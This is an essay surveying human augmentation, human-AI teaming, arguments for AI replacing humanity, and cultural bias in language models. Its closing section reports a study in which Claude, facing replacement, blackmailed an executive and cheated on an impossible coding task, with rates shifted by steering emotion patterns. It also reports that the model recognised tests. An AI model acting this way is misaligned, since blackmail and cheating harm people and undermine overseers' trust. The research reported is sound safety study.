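*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) presents a simple model of the bottleneck, in which Φ is the capacity of the natural brain. The information that passes between a person and an attached machine cannot exceed Φ, however powerful the machine, because the brain has to handle all of it. The person's ability to give real consent to what the combined system does is therefore limited, while AI keeps improving. Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain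 with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. If they add capacity Δφ, the limit rises to Φ + Δφ.

Kitamura concludes that this capacity has no limit, but his conclusion follows from the assumptions that organoids can grow without limit and that the new tissue counts as the person's own brain. He also assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to identity, so he recommends combining a smaller one with a machine. Nobody has yet used an organoid to make a healthy person think better. The model's more useful result is the ceiling, which applies to every device that leaves the brain unchanged.

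### The chess precedent

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that humans will not merge with AI by default. Surgeons could implant swords or guns in people's arms, he wrote, but nobody wants this because a tool works just as well in the hand. A calculator in the head would likewise be little better than one on the desk. Fully merging would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own.

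People do accept implants, such as cochlear implants and pacemakers, when a part of the body fails. Alexander's point about tools therefore applies mainly to healthy people, the group that the argument for keeping pace is about.

Alexander's other argument comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For about ten years afterwards, by his account, strong players working with chess programs could beat the programs alone. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at deciding which program to trust. Then the programs improved until the human added nothing. Alexander expects the same in other fields, and thinks hybrids will have lost their advantage before anyone can build a true merger. Eccentric rich people might still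 merge later, but they would only be "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

A human partner stops helping a program when she can no longer reliably tell which of its moves are mistakes. Suppose a player and a program disagree about 100 moves, and the program is right on 90 of them. If the player overrules it 20 times at random, on average she corrects 2 mistakes and introduces 18. She helps only if she is right more than half the times she overrules it, which gets harder as the program's remaining mistakes become too subtle for her to see. A faster link to the program does not improve her judgement about when to distrust it.

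Studies of other tasks fit this pattern. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone outperformed the human. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

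In a trial released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios to assess. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some left out important symptoms, and some overlooked the right answer when the model suggested it. The models are now old, but the failure lay in the exchange between person and machine, which is what an interface is supposed to improve. A faster interface could have let people convey more symptoms, but it would not have helped them judge which suggestions to believe.

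Chess, unlike most of life, has a fixed goal that nobody disputes. If the village asks which lament suits a particular wake, the answer depends partly on what the mourners want, and even a very clever AI could get it wrong if it chose without them. So humans still have a role, though they could fill it by talking to the machine. The chess precedent also concerns only winning. Someone who wants to understand the new world but doesn't need to be its strongest player might reasonably be glad to be slightly less far behind.

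### Genetic enhancement

Parents can already have embryos from fertility treatment ranked by genetic scores that weakly predict intelligence. If they choose the highest scorer of ten, the expected gain in IQ points is about

1.54 × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

The best of ten embryos typically scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, and a standard deviation is 15 IQ points. *R*² is the share of differences in IQ between people that the score predicts, which the formula halves because siblings vary less than strangers. A score that predicts 5 percent of these differences gives a gain of about 3.7 points, and one that predicts 16 percent gives about 6.5. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points in 2019, and the company Heliospect advertised more than six in 2024. The scores predict less well within families and for people without European ancestry, so the real gain may be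 smaller.

Even the higher figure is well within the ordinary difference between siblings. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would turn 20 in 2047, and the singer herself would gain nothing. Genetic enhancement might matter over several generations, but only if AI progress stopped or slowed for that long.

### Changes of mood and character

Motor implants have so far only read from the brain, so they offer little evidence about how deeper augmentation would affect feeling. Deep brain stimulation offers more evidence. Surgeons place electrodes deep inside the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and a device under the skin of the chest sends steady pulses to the electrodes. More than 150,000 people have had the treatment.

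In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man whose brain electrodes relieved his severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had liked the Rolling Stones and songs in Dutch. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and began listening to almost nothing else. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. In another Dutch case, a man with Parkinson's disease could move freely while his stimulator was on, but he became manic and ran up large debts. With it off, he was lucid but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it switched on again and live in a psychiatric hospital.

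Single cases cannot show how common such changes are. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients for *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006) and found that 19 (66 percent) felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, although their movement had improved. In 2015, Catharine Lewis and colleagues asked more directly about personality. One year after surgery, 6 of 27 patients (22 percent) thought theirs had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers (43 percent) thought the patient's had. Patients may miss changes that their families notice, or families may mistake the effects of a hard year for a change in personality. The samples are also very small, so the true rate behind the patients' 22 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 41 percent.

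Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018) that ethicists had come to accept, on thin evidence, that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many that discussed changes to personality or identity but few that had measured them. Doctors usually reduce a patient's medication after implanting the electrodes, and those drugs also affect mood and impulse control. The disease keeps progressing as well. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of a change the electrodes caused.

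An illness can also make a person unlike herself. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people treated with stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some felt it had made them more themselves. A healthy singer has no such illness to relieve, so any change in her character would be a loss or a risk.

The evidence shows only that brain stimulation can change what a person enjoys and how she behaves, sometimes without her noticing. Nobody knows how often this happens. An implant that controls a cursor carries little of this risk. An interface that wrote to the whole brain would carry much more, and could also make feelings adjustable, as Bernal imagined. Merge Labs hopes to reach nearly all of the brain.

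### Levin's case for many kinds of hybrid

The biologist Michael Levin does not think humans should aim to stay the same. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he argues that no sharp line separates organisms from machines, since people already live with insulin pumps and cochlear implants, and that every adult mind grew gradually from a single cell. He expects humans to diverge within a decade or two into many hybrids, with new senses and connections to other minds. He wants people to learn to recognise unfamiliar minds and live well beside them, which he calls "synthbiosis".

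Levin writes that a species dies out if it doesn't change but is no longer the same species if it does, and he sees the same paradox in each person's life. Puberty remodels the brain and its priorities. A caterpillar largely dismantles its brain as it becomes a butterfly, yet it keeps some of what it learned, adapted to its new body. He concludes that people should stop fearing change and take responsibility for guiding it.

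The caterpillar shows that something can survive a drastic rebuilding, but a butterfly has no use for most of what mattered to the caterpillar. Similarly, a hybrid singer might keep her ear for melody and apply it to something no villager would recognise as music. Levin would probably accept that, but someone who wants the laments to continue would not. His timetable also looks hasty, given that the best-known company has implanted a few dozen patients so far.

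His account of the body is more helpful because it suggests what a successful merger would need. Cells form one organism, he argues, because constant signalling binds them to goals that no single cell has. Cancer begins when some cells drop out of that network and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. By the same reasoning, a person and an AI would be one mind only if they shared goals as well as data, and an AI that stopped sharing those goals would resemble a tumour. Musk's faster link could supply the signals but not the common purpose that Altman hoped for.

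Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received a far simpler implant that read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. Gilbert, who interviewed her, reported that she came to regard it as part of herself. The company that made it ran out of money and the trial ended. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, but surgeons removed it against her wishes, and she felt she had lost part of who she was.

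## The dispute over being replaced by AI, 2015–2026

At his 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in 2015, Elon Musk argued with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about who should inherit the future. In a December 2026 interview with Tablet, Musk recalled wanting to ensure that humans would still exist, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a "specieist", meaning that he favoured his own species as a racist favours his own race. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," according to a Business Insider report that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* includes the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of Page describing digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

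Musk says he asked Page which side he was on, and then decided to found OpenAI so that at least one major AI organisation would care whether humans survived. The accounts of what Page said come from other people's memories, and they leave unclear whether he expected humans to die out, live on under the machines or join them. Even so, his remarks have become a common example of successionism, the view that replacing humanity with suitable AI would be acceptable or good.

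### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics* in 2017, gives a careful philosophical defence of successionism in the following steps.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. Designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and the other flaws that evolution gave humans, so these beings would live much better lives.
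3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would support better lives if people spent them on artificial beings.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, by having fewer children or none, so the cost to people now alive would be low.
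6. So once such beings are possible, people should bring the human species to an end and give its resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty and calls it only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

Step 4 needs a defence because large choices affect who will be born. If people go on polluting, different couples will meet and have different children, who will owe their existence to the pollution. None of those children could say that a cleaner world would have been better for them, yet most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees must also accept a reason to make the future better. When a choice changes who exists, a rule against lowering well-being can only forbid choosing the lower of two levels,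 which amounts to requiring the higher one. He adds that if harms counted and benefits did not, hardly any long-term policy would be permissible, since nearly all do some harm.

### From better lives to permission

Even if all this is right, the argument supports shrinking the human population better than it supports extinction. Suppose there are 100,000 units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and has a well-being of 50, while an artificial life uses 1 unit and has a well-being of 90.

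| Share of resources for humans | Human lives | Artificial lives | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Half | 5,000 | 50,000 | 4,750,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 90,000 | 8,150,000 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 99,000 | 8,915,000 |
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 9,000,000 |

Cutting the human share from 100 percent to 1 percent multiplies total well-being by almost 18, while cutting the last 1 percent adds less than 1 percent to that total and ends the species. Shiller could answer that each unit of resources still produces 18 times as much well-being when it goes to artificial beings. But step 4 requires weighing the improvement against the loss, and the final cut brings the smallest improvement and what many people would consider the greatest loss. Shiller allows that people might keep "a token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity.

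Step 5 is also doubtful. Shiller says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial descendants. If Scheffler is right about how much people's projects depend on later generations, company would not be enough. The singer would also need the descendants to care about what she was teaching them.

The larger difficulty is that people usually have no duty to make way for others who would have better lives. Shiller extends Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. But a couple who know that their neighbours' children would be happier have no duty to stay childless and pay for the neighbours to have more. Shiller partly accepts this when he mentions a right to reproductive autonomy. If people have that right, a few families can prevent the extinction he recommends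 by continuing to have children, and it would be wrong to stop them.

Shiller also considers the proposal to improve humans instead of replacing them. He replies that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even a perfected human would need farmland and living space. An upload would not need farmland, but she would still have a mind shaped by evolution, and on present estimates she would cost far more to run than an AI doing the same work. So the argument that the villagers should step aside for designed minds also applies to the uploaded singer.

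Shiller grants that hardships can make a human life better, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal number of them. Designers could give artificial beings gambling problems or failed romances if these turned out to be good for them, and could presumably also work out how much grief was best. He concedes that sceptics may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. In a footnote, he considers it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth. Readers who find that monstrous may want to re-examine steps 3 and 4.

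### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn successionism into a movement. He defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main conditions are that the AI be conscious and that it keep generating new abilities and new kinds of value. He calls the second condition autopoiesis, borrowing biologists' term for systems that produce themselves.

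Neither condition requires the successor to treat humans well or to continue anything they made. A joyful and endlessly inventive AI could meet both and still clear the village to build a data centre. The first condition is also hard to check, because people disagree about whether even an exact silicon copy of a brain would feel anything.

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" in a San Francisco mansion. He said the guests included founders of AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a second symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organisers let her in on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. The attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI,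 and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

Faggella told the audience to imagine consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, why not let it? The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool that helped people flourish, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

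The guests wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out the best way to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and theirs. The biologist expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. Others hoped for longer lives, better minds and eventually uploading.

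The invitation-only event shows that some people who build advanced AI hold these opinions, but not how common the opinions are in the industry, because such events attract people who already find the subject appealing. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier has said that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, and that some of them consider it unethical to have human babies. He was describing conversations, not a survey.

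Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, offers a gentler version of the argument. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they also have less need of one, because young children are too weak to do serious harm, and by the time they are strong enough, their parents have had years to find out what they are like.

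### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. On 5 October 2026 he used the phrase much more cheerfully, writing that "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Musk had finally torn off the mask, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood him to mean a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) interpreted the post more mildly, as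 recasting an old warning, with Musk still concerned about the dangers of AI.

His other statements that autumn fit a loss of human control better than human extinction. Later in October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to stay in charge of machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He thought such machines would observe people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In December he told Tablet that humanity should remain as a safeguard because nobody yet knew how robust digital intelligence was. He most liked the future in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligences look after humans and help them thrive.

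*The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) quotes Marcus's reply that "bootloaders exist to be replaced". In a computer, though, a bootloader stays on the machine and runs again after a crash, which is close to the role Musk described in December. Musk fired Michael Druggan, an xAI employee who had written that people should "accept that fate" if a worthy successor harvested human bodies for their atoms.

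So Musk was probably not calling for human extinction. But a world where people have no control and machines watch them as if they were chimpanzees is very like Bernal's human zoo, and someone who objects to the zoo will find this world little better. The post's only measure of success is also how far superintelligence spreads, with no mention of any benefit to the people who started it.

### Alexander's conditions

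Scott Alexander, whose doubts about merging appeared in the same 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, could imagine siding with either Page or Musk. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that no human could follow and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thought the most likely outcome lay between the two, and set out what would make him more willing to accept a successor:

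- It is conscious.
- It consists of many distinct individuals.
- It cares about art, science and philosophy for more than their usefulness.
- It does not take over by force.

The second condition rules out a single immense mind with nobody to talk to, which Faggella's conditions permit. Alexander was unsure whether a society of copies of one language model would be more like a nation or a hive. On the third condition, he expected almost any powerful machine to study physics, because physics is useful. But music may be a side effect of how human brains work, and training an AI hard for one goal could remove it. This is Bostrom's worry about leisure, except that developers do the selecting instead of the market.

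Alexander does not list human survival as a requirement, or that the successors know any human songs. In his optimistic story, humans might die out because sex robots are more fun than real relationships, and he could still regard the result as basically fine. But he insists that a successor worth having won't appear by default, and that producing one takes the same work as making AI trustworthy. Page's side and Musk's side therefore have a common task for some years, whichever future they prefer.

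### Loyalty to one's own kind

Alexander felt some resistance to being replaced even by AI that met every condition. To explore this, he imagined an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than humans. He bet that if people found a clever way to defeat them, even Page would want to use it. He also asked whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out, and thought this would be a very strange use of the word.

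The case is a poor test of loyalty to one's species, because the aliens are murderers, and anyone may resist murder without preferring their own species. Alexander himself explains the resistance by rights to life, liberty and property. Bernard Williams described a better test in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). His aliens are benevolent and fair-minded, and conclude after careful thought that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", which is nearly what Musk says he asked Page.

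Shiller would call the answer a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But a villager who wants her people to have grandchildren is loyal in a different way from one who thinks outsiders' suffering doesn't count. Only the second resembles a racist, and the first kind of loyalty is enough to refuse Shiller's proposal.

Faggella asks people to rise above such attachments and take the perspective of the cosmos. Samuel replies in Vox that nothing has value from that perspective, because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This answers the demand to be impartial but doesn't help decide who "we" are. The uploaded singer is an outsider if the villagers' loyalty is to *Homo sapiens*. If they are loyal to the people they grew up with, she is one of them and has a stronger claim than an unknown human on another continent.

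### Why successionism spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, examines why people would come to believe successionism, not whether it is true. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may dread the danger, grieve over becoming obsolete and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. An ideology in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good relieves all of these feelings. The essay predicts that people will assemble such an ideology from existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, the belief that progress is inevitable and Moravec's comparison of machines to children. AI systems may help to spread it, since users may protect a chatbot that persuades them it is conscious.

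One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. The objection is fair, because explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show whether it is true, and the essay gives no evidence, such as interviews or surveys, that people became successionists for these reasons. Its explanation would also apply to merging, which lets AI developers believe they can be heroes, stay on the winning side and enjoy the future in person.

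The essay's appendix replies to successionists more directly. It argues that they tend to defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as though they had shown that the forms likely to happen soon are good. It also argues that humans are far from their own limits, so a wiser humanity should make the decision later. The first reply applies only partly to Shiller's article, because he argues from explicit assumptions about what the successors would be like. The second is hard for any successionist to answer, since a delay of a few centuries would matter little if the successors' future will last billions of years.

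### Torres on uploading as replacement

Torres, who belonged to the transhumanist movement for ten years and is now among its harshest critics, denies that uploading is an alternative to succession. In Tech Policy Press, Torres calls uploading people and replacing them with independent AIs two forms of "digital eugenics", because both eliminate biological humans. In later essays, Torres treats Altman's hope of merging with AI as part of the same programme.

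The charge combines three complaints. One is that an upload would be someone else, since selves cannot be duplicated. This argument doesn't show that a single upload made by gradual replacement would be someone else, and it doesn't apply to an implant that leaves the brain in place.

The second complaint is that the species would end. Torres is right about this if everyone uploads, but whether it is a loss depends on what gives humanity its value, which Frick left open. The investor Peter Thiel would change the species drastically but refuse to upload. When a New York Times columnist asked whether he wanted the human race to endure, he hesitated before saying yes, then described people remaking their whole bodies to become immortal. But he said he would rather have his body than be a program that simulated him.

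Torres's remaining complaint is that hardly anyone has agreed to any of this. Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over, and suggests that an attempted handover could lead to war. The figure is rhetorical, but most people would very likely refuse if asked today. Torres extends the charge to Alexander, who argued in October 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave people in a "permanent civilizational childhood" or an early grave. Calling him a supporter of extinction goes too far, since he rejects a successor that takes over by force, although people could lose a future they wanted even without force.

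### Whether consent marks the difference

Advocates of uploading agree with successionists that the future need not be biological. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and most people who hope to be uploaded could say the same. But advocates of uploading also agree with humanists like Carson that the future should include people who are alive now, or at least people continuous with them. Advocates of moderate augmentation are closer to the humanists, because they keep the body as well. Samuel points out that humans have never been a fixed type, and that farming changed even the shape of their jaws. She therefore finds it inadequate to permit technology only for curing disease, a restriction she associates with Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human".

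Consent cannot justify accepting uploading while rejecting replacement, because replacement can also be voluntary. Shiller's humans decide to have fewer children, and nobody forces them. Consent does distinguish Shiller's position from Druggan's, and a voluntary clinic from a compulsory one.

Individual choices can also add up to an outcome nobody chose. Suppose the singer's village has 1,000 people, births balance deaths, and 2 percent of the remaining residents freely choose to upload each year. After 60 years about 300 are left (1,000 × 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 298). If the school needs more pupils than a village that size can supply, it closes. The remaining villagers never agreed to lose their school, even though everyone who uploaded consented. The villagers' children will then have more reason to leave than their grandparents did.

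A vote would not fully solve this. If everyone had a veto, one objector could forbid even a cochlear implant, while under majority rule 51 percent of the village could convert the other 49. People not yet born can't vote under either rule. The *Memetics* essay concludes that the living have no right to choose extinction on their behalf, but people who never exist have no complaint to make, unlike a child born into a changed world.

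A more useful test is what happens to people who refuse. Augmentation can go ahead even if some people refuse it, and so can uploading, provided the uploads leave those people land, income and a say in the laws they live under. Full replacement can't, because even one village that kept having children would defeat its purpose. By this test, Shiller's version with small surviving communities is closer to uploading than to extinction, and the biologist's plan in New York does badly because most people would never get the chance to accept or refuse.

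The test is hard for uploading to pass too, because people must have a real option to refuse for as long as they want one. If employers, banks and hospitals gradually stopped dealing with biological people, the last villager to upload would sign the same consent form as the first but would have no realistic way to refuse.

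## How much culture and emotion language models have inherited, 2022–2026

An AI researcher at Faggella's New York symposium expected the human spirit to live on in AI. Put more carefully, his claim is that people already pass on their culture, without uploading anyone, when they train a language model on human writing. Moravec also expected machines to inherit culture, but he could only speculate. Researchers can now compare what models write with what people in different countries think and write, and look inside the models for traces of human emotion.

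### What training on text passes on

Developers make a language model by having a program predict the next piece of text, across hundreds of billions of words or more, and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. The program will predict the rest of a condolence letter better if it has picked up grammar, the customs of mourning and what bereaved people tend to say. Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant.

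In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define culture as information that individuals acquire from one another and that can affect their behaviour. They count learning from other people's products, such as books, as social learning. By this definition, a language model has acquired a great deal of culture, and it passes some on when it explains a poem to a student. They argue that culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, and that machines now take part in all three. An image generator adds variation when it combines an armchair with an avocado, a chatbot transmits what it learned from books, and a music service affects selection by influencing which songs people hear and keep.

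Much of the singer's tradition would never reach a model. The words of her laments might be on a website, but her grandmother taught her to breathe by putting a hand on her ribs, and nobody wrote down when the neighbours should join in at a wake. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little text for a model to learn from. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that models represent these languages and their speakers poorly, so people who polish their writing with a model may gradually erode their own culture. They also note that people have used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages.

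Text records bodily experience only as description. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews evidence that human concepts grow out of seeing, touching and moving, and that concepts of concrete things have the most stable meanings across languages. Researchers still dispute whether a system can learn what words mean from words alone. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Beyond the Reflective Surface* (2025), says developers use only some of the data about humans available to them, so AI gives "only a very partial and often distorted view" of people.

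Film and sound could fill some of these gaps. Recordings of enough wakes would show when the neighbours join in, but not what it is like to find a dead brother's coat still hanging by the door.

### Whose values the models express

In 2024 Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys of values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' answers came closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but did not remove their default lean toward Western values.

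*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a test in which versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini responded to ten personal dilemmas, about matters such as marriage and authority at work, for people in ten countries and in seven languages. The researchers scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey. On average, the responses were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results for the country concerned. The gap was 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria, so a Nigerian woman who asked whether to leave her mother for a job in the city might get advice that her neighbours would find selfish. For Japan, the responses were 0.43 points less individualist than the survey results, because they fitted a traditional stereotype better than what Japanese people now tell surveyors.

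The cause of this skew is uncertain. Tao and colleagues attributed it to the training data, which are mostly in English. But *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the same Western clustering in models from the United States, Europe and China, including models intended for Chinese or Arabic speakers. One model adapted for Arabic moved no closer to Arab values. The study attributes more of the skew to the usual test, in which researchers ask ten survey questions in English and plot the answers on a two-dimensional map. This is a good reason to distrust a model's position on the map, but it explains less of the skew in the dilemmas, which were a different kind of test in seven languages.

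Models can also answer in ways far from their default. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 questions from the World Values Survey and found that models matched only a few countries well, but that changing the language of the question could shift their answers considerably. A person raised in one village can't take on another country's outlook just because someone speaks to her in its language. Since models can give a much wider range of answers than they usually do, a minority culture might remain available in a model for decades while hardly anyone thought to ask for it.

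### Whether AI makes writing more alike

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers found individual stories more creative when they drew on ideas from an AI, but the stories were more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional essay by a human contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

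Some cultures may lose more than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote about their own cultural practices, some with an AI suggesting words as they typed. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles.

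Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and allowed 55 of them to use a language model. Those who relied on it heavily were more likely to take neither side, and more often said their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who used it most.

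A second test by the same team avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students had written essays on self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The models made larger changes than the students had, and moved nearly all the essays in the same direction, while the students' smaller revisions had varied. The models' versions ended up more like one another than like anything a student had written. The models sometimes altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", but in a model's version the country was waiting only until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy the advantages. The models also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, which shows that counting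 emotional words is a poor way to judge a writer's feelings.

Machines have also begun to influence selection, since people use them to judge other people's work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2026. Language models wrote 21 percent of the reviews. These reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and their scores were a point higher on average.

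Claims that whole websites have become more uniform since ChatGPT rest on weaker evidence than the controlled experiments do. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, treat it as an arrow, and average the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that one common version of this method mostly measures length. When they cut 20,000 Reddit comments to ten words each, the average cosine was 0.904. When they kept 150 words of each, it was 0.968, although the authors and topics were the same. That difference of 0.064 is eight times the rise that Liu had earlier reported among conservative users after late 2022. An apparent loss of variety in 575,000 Stack Exchange answers was also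 an effect of length. Liu and Shu do treat Doshi and Hauser's experimental result as genuine.

Uniformity could build up if new models learn from the output of old ones. Brinkmann and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-generated data narrows a model's output to a few common traits. Suppose a verse appears in one of every 1,000 laments, and a new model learns only from 1,000 laments that an older model produced at the same rates. The chance that the verse is missing from all of them is

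0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the verse is missing, no later model in the chain can learn it. Developers use far larger collections that also contain human writing, so real losses should be slower. Those losses would still affect a village's laments long before famous pop songs. Villagers who kept singing the verse and posting recordings could put it back.

### How researchers found emotion concepts in Claude

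Emotion is harder to test than opinion or style. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of emotion inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which the neuroscientist Nicole Rust wrote about. They started with 171 words for emotions, from "blissful" to "grief-stricken". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 stories, twelve on each of 100 topics. Each story was about a character who felt the emotion, and Claude wrote it without using the word itself.

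The team then recorded the model's internal activity on these stories. The pattern for an emotion is, roughly,

average activity in stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions.

They also removed variation that appeared in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in the model's internal activity that could be more or less active as the model processed any other text.

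The patterns responded to what a situation meant as well as to how people described it. In one test, a cheerful user wrote that he had taken Tylenol, his pain was gone and he wanted more. The "terrified" pattern was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The main difference among the 171 patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

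To find out whether the patterns affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them. In one test, Claude played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. In another, it had to write a program to meet a speed requirement that no honest solution could satisfy. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail in the first test and cheating in the second.

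| Behaviour | Pattern | Pattern weakened | No change | Pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the finished one recognised such scenarios as tests so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so unpleasant emotions did not always lead to worse behaviour. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" in the programming test, Claude cheated more, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. The pattern therefore affected more than Claude's choice of words.

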